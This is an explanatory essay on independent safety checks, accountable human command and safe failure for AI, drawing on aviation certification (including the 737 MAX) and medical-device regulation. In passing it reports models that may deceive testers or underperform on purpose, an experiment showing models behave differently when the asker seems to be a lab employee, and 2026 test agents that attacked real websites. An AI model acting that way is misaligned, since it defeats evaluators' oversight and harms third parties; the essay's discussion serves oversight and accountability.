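# What it would take to require independent safety checks and accountable human command of AI systems

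## What are the three demands, and why are they being made of AI?

People commonly set three conditions for trusting an AI system with work that can hurt someone: independent verification, accountable human command and demonstrated safe failure. Independent verification means people who neither answer to the system's maker nor depend on it have checked the maker's safety claims. Accountable human command means a particular person has the final say over the system while it runs, including the authority to stop it, and named people answer for what it does. Demonstrated safe failure means someone has shown with evidence that harm stays within acceptable limits when the system breaks down. All three are much older than AI, and the people who press for them usually have aircraft or medical devices in mind.

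### An agent with access to hospital records

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent (a program built on an AI model that acts as well as producing text) edit patients' medication records. The agent reads letters from other clinics, works out what has changed, and updates the dose. Its supplier says the agent gets at most one edit in 100,000 wrong.

Independent verification would establish whether to believe that figure. Someone outside the supplier has to find out how the supplier counted errors, which records it used, and whether those records resemble this hospital's. Even if the figure holds up, at 2,000 edits a day the hospital could see a wrong dose about every fifty days.

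Accountable human command means that a nurse who notices a problem at three in the morning knows who can switch the agent off, and that the patient's family knows who will explain what happened. Demonstrated safe failure is evidence of what happens when the network drops halfway through an update or the agent starts rewriting every record on a ward. It should show whether the agent halts, whether staff can restore the old records, and whether they can keep treating patients in the meantime. The usual way to get this evidence is to cause such faults on purpose, before any patient is at risk.

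Meeting one demand does little to meet the others. A hospital can appoint an excellent medical director to answer for an agent whose error rate nobody outside the supplier has measured. An agent can stop cleanly whenever it detects a fault and still enter wrong doses when it detects none. Stopping can also cause harm. If a bank's payment agent stops in the middle of a payroll run, some people won't get their wages. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition with an acceptably low risk of harm that a system can enter after a fault. Somebody has to work out what that condition is for each setting.

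### Claims and checks

A safety claim is a specific statement about a system's risk, under stated conditions, that evidence could show to be false. The supplier's error rate becomes a safety claim once the supplier states which records and settings it covers. "We take patient safety seriously" is a general assurance that no audit finding could contradict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than twenty organizations, gives a similar example of a trivial claim, that a company thought about safety before releasing its system. An auditor could confirm this, but the public would learn almost nothing. The proposal therefore calls for auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as against the companies' own statements.

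Standards bodies sort checks by who performs them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines a first-party check as one the provider carries out on its own product. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A third-party check is done by a person or organization that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. The supplier's own tests of the hospital agent are first-party, the hospital's trial on its wards is second-party, and tests by a laboratory with no stake in either business would be third-party. The standard's examples of second parties also include regulators, because they represent the interests of users.

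The vocabulary also classes a check as first-party if an external body does it on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical drug company that funds a trial, selects the investigators, decides which findings may appear, and then assures patients that the process was independent.

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, which is a fairly weak requirement. An assessor (an outside person or body that carries out independent verification) may meet it and still need the AI company's goodwill to be given access again. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back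 in." Independent verification therefore has to exclude dependence on the company as well as control by it.

Engineers also distinguish verification from validation. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, and validation shows that the specification was right for the purpose. NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that a product conforms to its requirements. For validation, NASA wants engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product for its users. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, summarizes the two as "Did we build it right?" and "Did we build the right thing?"

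Suppose the hospital specified that the agent should enter the dose given in the most recent letter. The agent does so every time, so it passes verification. But some specialists change a dose by telephone after the letter has gone out, and the agent then overwrites the correct dose with the old one. Checking the agent against the specification would not find this mistake, because the mistake is in the specification.

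ISO/IEC also treat verification as stronger than validation. They describe verification as confirming the truthfulness of a claim, typically about results already obtained, and validation as confirming the plausibility of a claim about future use. Most of what a hospital wants to know is about future use, so even a very good check will give it a well-supported judgment that the agent is likely to be safe there, not proof. People who call for "independent verification" of AI generally mean both activities, and they are right to, because an agent that faithfully follows a bad specification is still dangerous.

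### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these three words interchangeably, and specialists have not agreed on definitions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, acknowledges in its AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* that the meanings vary across cultures and languages. It uses "responsibility" for a causal link between an actor and an outcome. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a research survey, ties the word to obligations defined in advance. The survey's usage is more helpful for deciding who must do what before anything goes wrong.

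Responsibility in that sense is a duty attached to a task. At the hospital, a pharmacist might have the duty to review every edit the agent marks as doubtful.

Under the standard definition, from Bovens's article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an accountable actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The hospital's medical director might be accountable in this way to a health regulator. Liability is exposure to legal consequences such as damages. A court might impose it on the hospital or the supplier even if the pharmacist and the director had both done their jobs properly.

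On this definition, openness alone does not make anyone accountable. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, warns against treating accountability as a synonym for transparency or explainability. A hospital that publishes the agent's complete activity log is being transparent, but no one is accountable for what is in the log unless someone can demand an explanation of it and act on the answer.

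Accountability also differs from blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, holds that the person in charge first owes an explanation and becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. A medical director who signs off on a system she did not build can therefore accept a duty to explain what it does without conceding in advance that she will be to blame for every fault.

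Kun (2025) observes in *Can AI be Accountable?* that people too often cannot question today's AI or enter into a discussion with it, let alone sanction it, and explores ways to change that. For now, a hospital that gives a task to an AI agent remains accountable rather than the agent, and it has to decide which of its people will be accountable for the task.

Command requires authority. The *human in command* is the person with final authority over a system in operation, for example the pharmacist on duty. The *accountable executive* is a named senior person who has the authority and budget to ensure safety and who answers for it to a regulator. These will usually be different people. Either can hold the role without the power it requires. A pharmacist who can watch the agent but cannot stop it is not in command of it, and an executive with no money to fix a known fault can do little about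 it.

### Why outsiders cannot judge from public information

The hospital's supplier probably pays for access to the model inside its agent rather than building its own. The model would come from a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Brundage and colleagues limit this category to companies that train models no more than a year behind the state of the art, or that significantly extend what such models can do. They exclude firms that only build products on top of these models, but argue that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The hospital's inquiry therefore has to extend to the frontier developer, where most of the evidence is private.

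Outsiders can use the public products and read system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Brundage and colleagues consider this valuable but insufficient. Published results rarely include the precise conditions of a test or show that its findings apply to real use, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

They expect public information to become less adequate over time, for several reasons. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, so testing the public product reveals little about them. Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since details of how a model could assist with a biological weapon would be useful to an attacker. As systems come to combine several interacting models, the final output reveals less about how the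 system produced it. A very capable model might also deceive its testers or underperform on purpose.

Some early evidence suggests that models answer differently depending on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while presenting different identities. Models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average and are far from proof of deception, but they suggest that a member of the public and a company insider may see slightly different behavior from the same model.

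The people with access have a stake in the answer. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule. Outsiders don't face that pressure, but they mostly see only what an ordinary customer sees. The case for independent verification is that it would give access to people who have no stake in the answer.

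Brundage and colleagues think companies should publish more, and treat disclosure as the base on which audits build. But publication cannot replace audits, because some information is rightly secret, much of the material requires expert interpretation, and a public report cannot give auditors access to people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because auditors primarily need that access.

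This argument supports outside checks only if they are good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a poorly constructed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. Krywko reports that there is no standard for what a rigorous audit entails, and until there is one, that risk is real.

### Why the demand grew in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be undergoing tests of their hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside evaluation, but Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) both describe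 OpenAI giving its assessors much less access than its chief executive had promised. According to Jefferson Public Radio, nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favor of standards for the work, and California enacted two laws about evaluators. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that develop the models.

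### Why aviation and medical devices are the usual models

The maker of an airliner or an implanted heart device must submit evidence to an outside body before any passenger or patient relies on the product. The rules assign specific duties to specific organizations and post-holders. Once the product is in service, accidents and serious malfunctions trigger reports that can show regulators the original evidence was wrong. Few other industries combine all of this with products whose failures kill people, which is why AI is so often compared with these two.

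Both fields introduced much of this oversight after disasters. Brundage and colleagues note that American aviation standards rose sharply after high-profile accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 killed over 100 people. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive.

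The Air Commerce Act of 1926 is at least a partial exception. Aviation leaders championed the act, which made some certification compulsory, because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action on safety. People who want AI companies to accept outside checks before a catastrophe can cite this precedent, though the later crashes show that the early rules were far from enough.

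Mature rules did not prevent every lapse either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, so a lot of what looked like outside checking was first-party in ISO/IEC's terms.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect. An airliner or a heart device has a fixed purpose, while developers and their customers are putting the same frontier models into many critical sectors at once. Aircraft designs also change slowly, whereas Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

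## How does aviation establish that an aircraft is safe before it carries passengers?

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design by issuing a *type certificate*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU. The manufacturer must show that its design complies with the safety rules, and the regulator decides whether it has done so.

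The manufacturer and the regulator first settle which rules apply. For an American airliner, these are generally the standards in force on the day the manufacturer applies, and the application stays valid for five years. If the design includes something the standards did not anticipate, the FAA writes *special conditions*, which are extra rules for that design. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule. It can use analysis, simulators, ground tests and flight tests. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the main guidance on system safety, recommends getting the agency's agreement early.

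Next, the manufacturer's engineers take each function of the aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. Each answer is a *failure condition*, an effect of one or more faults on the whole aircraft. For example, thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. Losing them on a long, dry runway is a nuisance, but if one opens in flight, the crew may lose control. This happened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, and all 223 people on board died. The engineers list these conditions early because the list determines how much backup the design needs.

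### Setting a permitted probability for each failure

The American regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 covers most systems on an airliner. It requires that the more harm a failure condition could do, the rarer it must be. The FAA's guidance sets a probability limit for each grade of severity.

| Failure condition | What it could do | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience passengers | No limit |
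| Minor | Slightly increase the crew's workload or cause some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduce safety margins, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a small number of people, or overload the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill two or more people, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

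These are averages over the life of the fleet. If a manufacturer builds 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in total. At the maximum allowed rates, a major failure condition would occur about 600 times and a hazardous one about six times. A catastrophic one would have roughly a 6% chance of happening even once.

A single failure must also not be able to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, already told engineers to assume that any one part could fail on any flight. But the regulation, in the older wording that LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that a catastrophic condition be extremely improbable. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, added the single-failure requirement to the regulation.

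To show compliance, engineers analyze how individual parts could fail and how those failures could lead to a catastrophe. A *failure modes and effects analysis* starts with a part, such as a valve, and traces how its failure would affect the rest of the aircraft. A *fault tree* starts with the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers can then assign failure rates to the branches of the tree and calculate the probability of the catastrophe.

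The FAA treats the total as a supplement to engineering judgment. Failure data for parts are imprecise, so a result up to three times the limit may still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. A design that meets the limit still does not comply if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators derived the figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s, and the FAA's guidance recounts the reasoning. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new aircraft should therefore have less than one severe accident from system failures in ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave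 each an equal share of the total, which comes to one in a billion hours.

The estimate of a hundred possible catastrophic failures was not based on a count. The FAA has kept the resulting one-in-a-billion figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable service record, and it warns that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. Anyone who proposes the same standard for AI would have to redo the reasoning, which requires knowing how much harm the activity causes now and in how many distinct ways the system could cause a catastrophe. Nobody has a complete list of those ways for a general-purpose AI model.

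### When two channels fail together

Designers duplicate critical equipment because a single failure must not bring down an aircraft. Suppose either of two channels can do a job alone, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion, which is a tenth of the limit for a catastrophic condition.

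Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels at once. The sum becomes:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷

The pair now fails about once in ten million hours, a rate 1,000 times the original estimate and 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. A third channel wouldn't help if the same cause disabled it too. To get back under the limit, engineers would have to reduce shared causes to about one in 11,000 failures.

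The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its examples of shared causes include fire, leaking fluid, lost power, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements or maintenance. Engineers look for shared causes by checking what equipment sits close together in each part of the aircraft and working out what a bird strike or burst tire could damage at once. They also look for design errors that would affect several channels.

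The calculation is also wrong if one channel can fail without anyone noticing, because the second can then fail hours later and still leave the aircraft with neither. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one more fault could cause a catastrophe. For the pair above, the guidance would allow at most a one in 10,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present, so a person or an automatic check would have to test that channel about every ten flight hours.

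Two copies of the same program are the extreme case. Any mistake in the program is in both copies, and the same inputs will trigger it in both, so the shared portion is close to 100%.

### What certification does about software

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers cannot look up its failure rate as they would for a pump. Any mistake is there from the start and has an effect only when particular inputs reach it. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers rely on *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. Manufacturers must do more of this work when an error could cause more harm.

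For software, the main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Each piece of software gets a *design assurance level* from A to E, based on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the totals in the table. The last column shows how many of these objectives the developer must meet "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it.

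| Worst failure condition | Level | Total objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | E | 0 | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern *traceability*. At level A, the developer has to link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the source code and tests, and back again. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code with no requirement behind it counts against the developer even if it works correctly. Level A testing must also show that each condition within a decision in the code can change the outcome on its own.

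None of this produces a failure rate. Meeting all 71 objectives is good evidence of a careful process, and it is reasonable to expect fewer mistakes from that process than from one that meets only 26. But nobody has measured how many mistakes remain, and there is no method in the standard for converting 71 objectives into a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot show a rate that low in any practical amount of time. The probabilities in a fault tree describe failures that engineers can treat statistically, mostly in physical parts, while certification of the software relies on the development process.

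Even when a check is done "with independence," the checker can work for the same company as the author. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes two further layers of checking. Evaluators accredited by the aviation authority assess the product at four stages of development, and the authority oversees the evaluators. In the United States, though, many of the people who evaluate designs on the FAA's behalf work for the manufacturer.

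### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat farther forward, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose higher when it was already high. The rules require the controls to get heavier as the nose rises. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

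MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor on any flight, although the aircraft had two. It could also activate again five seconds after a pilot had corrected it.

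Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure condition. A major condition is allowed to occur as often as once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. The Indonesian investigators of the first crash noted that a hazardous or catastrophic rating would have required a failure modes analysis and a fault tree, which the major rating did not require.

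The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds. The manuals did not explain MCAS to airline pilots. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulator sessions that Boeing used to support the rating reproduced the tail movement but not the failed sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. A committee of the House of Representatives found that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic.

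On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem, and it allowed the fleet to keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after its sensor also gave false readings, killing 157 people.

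The FAA delegated certification work to Boeing through Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a unit inside a company make certification findings on the FAA's behalf while its members stay on the company's payroll. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the 2016 changes.

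Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA has never had enough staff to check everything. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But a regulator that delegates a check still needs enough information to notice when a system has become more dangerous than it was rated, and the people who needed to notice this about MCAS didn't have that information.

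Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can maneuver an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. It also cannot delegate certain findings about critical new design features until it has reviewed the underlying assumptions about human behavior.

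Under the act, the FAA also had to require clearer documentation of failure modes and of how quickly pilots respond to them, which its 2024 guidance covers. A manufacturer whose safety argument depends on the crew should verify that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If it cannot verify all three, it has to change the system or the task. The FAA still does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a crew error.

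The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and activates only once for each high-angle event.

### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

Ribeiro and colleagues repeat the common claim that no significant aviation accident has been linked to the use of DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with this claim if it is about coding mistakes, because investigators found no sign that the MCAS code departed from its requirements. MCAS moved the tail when the sensor reported a high angle, as Boeing had specified. The fault was in the specification, as it was for the hospital agent that overwrote correct doses.

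DO-178C largely takes the system's requirements as given and checks the software against them. If software follows a bad requirement and the aircraft crashes, record keepers can attribute the accident to the requirement and not count it against the software, which makes the software's safety record much less impressive than it sounds. Even apart from that problem, the record isn't perfect. In 2008, the flight-control software of a Qantas Airbus A330 mishandled false angle-of-attack data and twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people but killing no one.

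The record is still good evidence that the process, together with backup systems and pilots who can take over, stops coding mistakes from killing people. But it provides little evidence about whether the process catches bad requirements. A hazard rating that is too low makes this problem worse, because developers are then required to check the software less rigorously. The weakness is more serious for AI, because developers often cannot write a complete requirement.

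### Why neural networks do not fit

DO-178C assumes that an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it. Suppose a neural network that reads runway signs through a camera is required to recognize a sign in rain. Engineers train the network on pictures instead of writing code for rain, and the training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights that together produce every answer. No particular weight implements the rain requirement, and a reviewer cannot identify the weights that serve no requirement. Zietsman quotes research for EASA that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

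Zietsman also points out that some AI systems, such as language models that choose their words partly by chance, can give different outputs for the same input. Removing this randomness would not solve the problem, because a network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time and still be impossible to trace line by line.

Researchers have made some progress at the lower levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) argues that a machine-learning system can meet the objectives for level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) examined 23 objectives for a sign-reading network at level C. The developers met 14 directly and covered four by testing the trained network instead of the final executable code. They justified the other five through the design of the surrounding system, which limits the effects of the network's mistakes.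 The analysis left out areas such as planning and quality assurance, where neural networks pose few special problems.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C for selected applications, but that standard methods are insufficient above that level. One workaround is to add a run-time safety net that corrects the network's known errors.

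EASA extends the checking to the data and the training, an approach it calls *learning assurance*. In conventional development, which follows a V shape, engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests at each stage. EASA's W-shaped version adds stages in the middle for training the model and verifying what it has learned. Developers must define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, then show that the model is stable and robust throughout them, including in unusual cases. They must also set a numerical bound on how well the model's performance carries over to unseen data.

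In November 2025, EASA proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. A joint European and American group is writing an industry standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026. According to Zietsman, the standard replaces tracing of code with tracing of data and models, and accepts statistical limits on performance instead of requiring fully predictable behavior. Zietsman is promoting his own framework for AI governance documents, but his description fits EASA's approach.

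The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and it favors starting where a failure would do less harm. In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described both agencies' documents as initial guidance for future certification. Aviation therefore has a plausible method for narrow, fixed networks but no settled method for the most critical uses. Neither agency has a finished method for a general-purpose model with an open-ended task, such as the model inside the hospital agent.

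### Is certification too slow for AI?

Certification takes years. Elwell told the Senate that certifying the 737 MAX, an update of an existing aircraft, took five years and 110,000 hours of work by FAA staff. A frontier AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Manufacturers rarely publish what they spend on certification itself, but delays can be expensive. In October 2025 Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge after it moved the first delivery of its 777X, originally due in 2020, to 2027.

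The rules change even more slowly. According to the FAA's account of its 2024 rule, an advisory group recommended consistent criteria for system safety in May 2010. EASA adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020, and the FAA's version took effect more than four years after that. People are right to say that a legislature could not keep detailed AI rules up to date this way.

The FAA still approved new technology during those 14 years, using special conditions for features that its general rules did not cover. DO-178C sets objectives without prescribing a method, and Ribeiro and colleagues find nothing in it that rules out Agile development, in which programmers work in short, repeated cycles. Much of the burden depends on the possible harm. A passenger entertainment system at level E has no objectives to meet. Similarly, an AI system that recommends films would not need as much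 scrutiny as one that changes drug doses.

A change to a certified aircraft does not necessarily restart the whole process. Under FAA guidance, the manufacturer has to assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result can range from a short statement that the old evidence still holds to a new plan for showing compliance.

This last reply is weaker for AI. An engineer who changes a valve can usually say which systems the change affects, but a developer who retrains a model may change its behavior anywhere, including in unintended tasks, so it is hard to show that old evidence still applies. The hospital's supplier would have to either repeat most of its checks whenever the underlying model changed or keep using an older model until the checks on the new one were complete. Airlines already accept the second arrangement, since they fly the certified version of an aircraft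 while the manufacturer works on the next one.

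## How are medical devices checked, and what happens when the device is AI?

Aviation regulators are still working out how to certify neural networks, but medical regulators have allowed them in hospitals for years. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices (Warraich, Tazbaz and Califf, 2025, *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine*). The FDA asks how a company wrote and tested its software, but much of its decision depends on how well the device performs a stated task, which evaluators can measure without tracing individual weights in the network.

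### How a device's purpose determines the evidence

The manufacturer starts by stating the device's *intended use*, which covers its purpose, users and setting. Suppose a neural network can recognize blocked arteries in brain scans. A company could sell it to alert a specialist to a possible stroke while a radiologist still reads every scan, or to tell doctors which scans nobody needs to read. The network would make the same mistakes in both products, but in the second no doctor would read the scans it wrongly cleared, so a regulator should want much stronger evidence for that use.

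The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes simple products such as tongue depressors, and most Class I devices need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as implanted defibrillators. The EU has four classes. It puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, the second-lowest. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software goes in class III, the highest.

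The class largely determines which route the manufacturer takes to market.

| Route | When it applies | Who examines what | New clinical evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) (US) | A similar device is already legally on sale | The FDA, or an accredited reviewer for some devices, compares the two | Usually not |
| De Novo (US) | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | The FDA weighs risks and benefits, and writes controls for later devices of that kind | Often |
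| Premarket approval (US) | The device is in class III | The FDA examines evidence of safety and effectiveness, and usually inspects the factory | Almost always |
| CE marking (EU) | The device is above the lowest class | A *notified body* audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews technical documents | Always a clinical evaluation, but generally a new trial only for class III and implants |

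Notified bodies are mostly private companies. National authorities designate and supervise them, but manufacturers choose and pay them.

Nearly all AI devices in the United States have taken the 510(k) route. The manufacturer picks an earlier device, called a *predicate*, and argues that the new one is *substantially equivalent*, meaning that it has the same intended use and that any difference in technology raises no new kind of safety question. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) notes that this route does not require prospective testing on people, so many AI devices reach hospitals with little or no clinical evaluation. Each cleared device can then become a predicate itself, and after several rounds a new product may be only distantly related to any device that was tested on patients.

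The FDA has used two of these routes for software that looks for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. In April 2024 it granted a De Novo request for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk from 22 measurements. MedTech Dive reports that the maker, Prenosis, supported the request with a study of 750 people at three sites, and that later sepsis tools could use the software as a predicate. Another company, Bayesian Health, submitted a 510(k) for its sepsis tool in March 2025, and the FDA database shows that the decision took almost 14 months.

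The clearance letter from the FDA (2026) puts Bayesian's tool in class II and covers only its stated uses, which are narrow. The summary that Innolitics (2026) reproduces allows staff to use the tool as one input but not as the sole determining factor, and it excludes monitoring how patients respond to treatment. Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News (2026) that the company had spent years working with the FDA on defining sepsis, testing the model in varied hospitals and assessing risks such as missed cases. She has an interest in making the process sound demanding, but a 510(k) can involve more than showing similarity to an older product.

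### From hazard to residual risk

Manufacturers usually organize their own risk analysis around ISO 14971, an international standard for medical devices. One such device is software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and moves suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue.

The company first identifies each *hazard*, or potential source of harm. One hazard is that the software fails to flag a blockage. The company then identifies the *hazardous situation*, the circumstances that expose someone to the hazard. Here, the unflagged scan waits behind flagged ones while part of the patient's brain goes without blood. The *harm* is the resulting disability or death.

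The company then estimates the risk, which combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Suppose the hospitals using the software scan 10,000 patients a year, 500 of them have a blockage, and the software misses 10% of the blockages, or 50. If one in five of the patients with a missed blockage waits long enough for the delay to matter, ten people are in the hazardous situation. If three of those ten suffer lasting damage that faster treatment would have prevented, the software harms about three patients a year.

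If this is too many, the company adds *risk controls*. ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, protective measures second and warnings last. The company could redesign the queue so that no unflagged scan waits more than 15 minutes, add an alarm for scans that the software cannot process, and state in the instructions that the absence of a flag does not rule out a stroke. The warning is the weakest control because it works only if a busy radiologist remembers it.

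Suppose the time limit cuts the share of missed patients who wait too long from one in five to one in 50. The risk that remains after the controls, called the *residual risk*, is then about one harmed patient every three years. The company has to confirm that the control works and creates no serious new hazard. It then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, if necessary by weighing it against the benefit to the 450 patients whose blockages the software flagged. After the product goes on sale, the company has to keep collecting information and correct the analysis when its estimates are wrong.

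Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within legal requirements. The standard has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor can therefore find that a company followed its risk policy exactly and still think the policy is too lax. The calculation also depends on the 10% miss rate, which the company may have measured on scans from hospitals unlike the ones that buy the software.

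### What happened when outsiders tested a sepsis model

One of the most widely deployed sepsis models reached American hospitals without FDA review. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gave every patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It also raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model had some value, because it caught 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time, but staff had to deal with nearly 7,000 alerts to find them.

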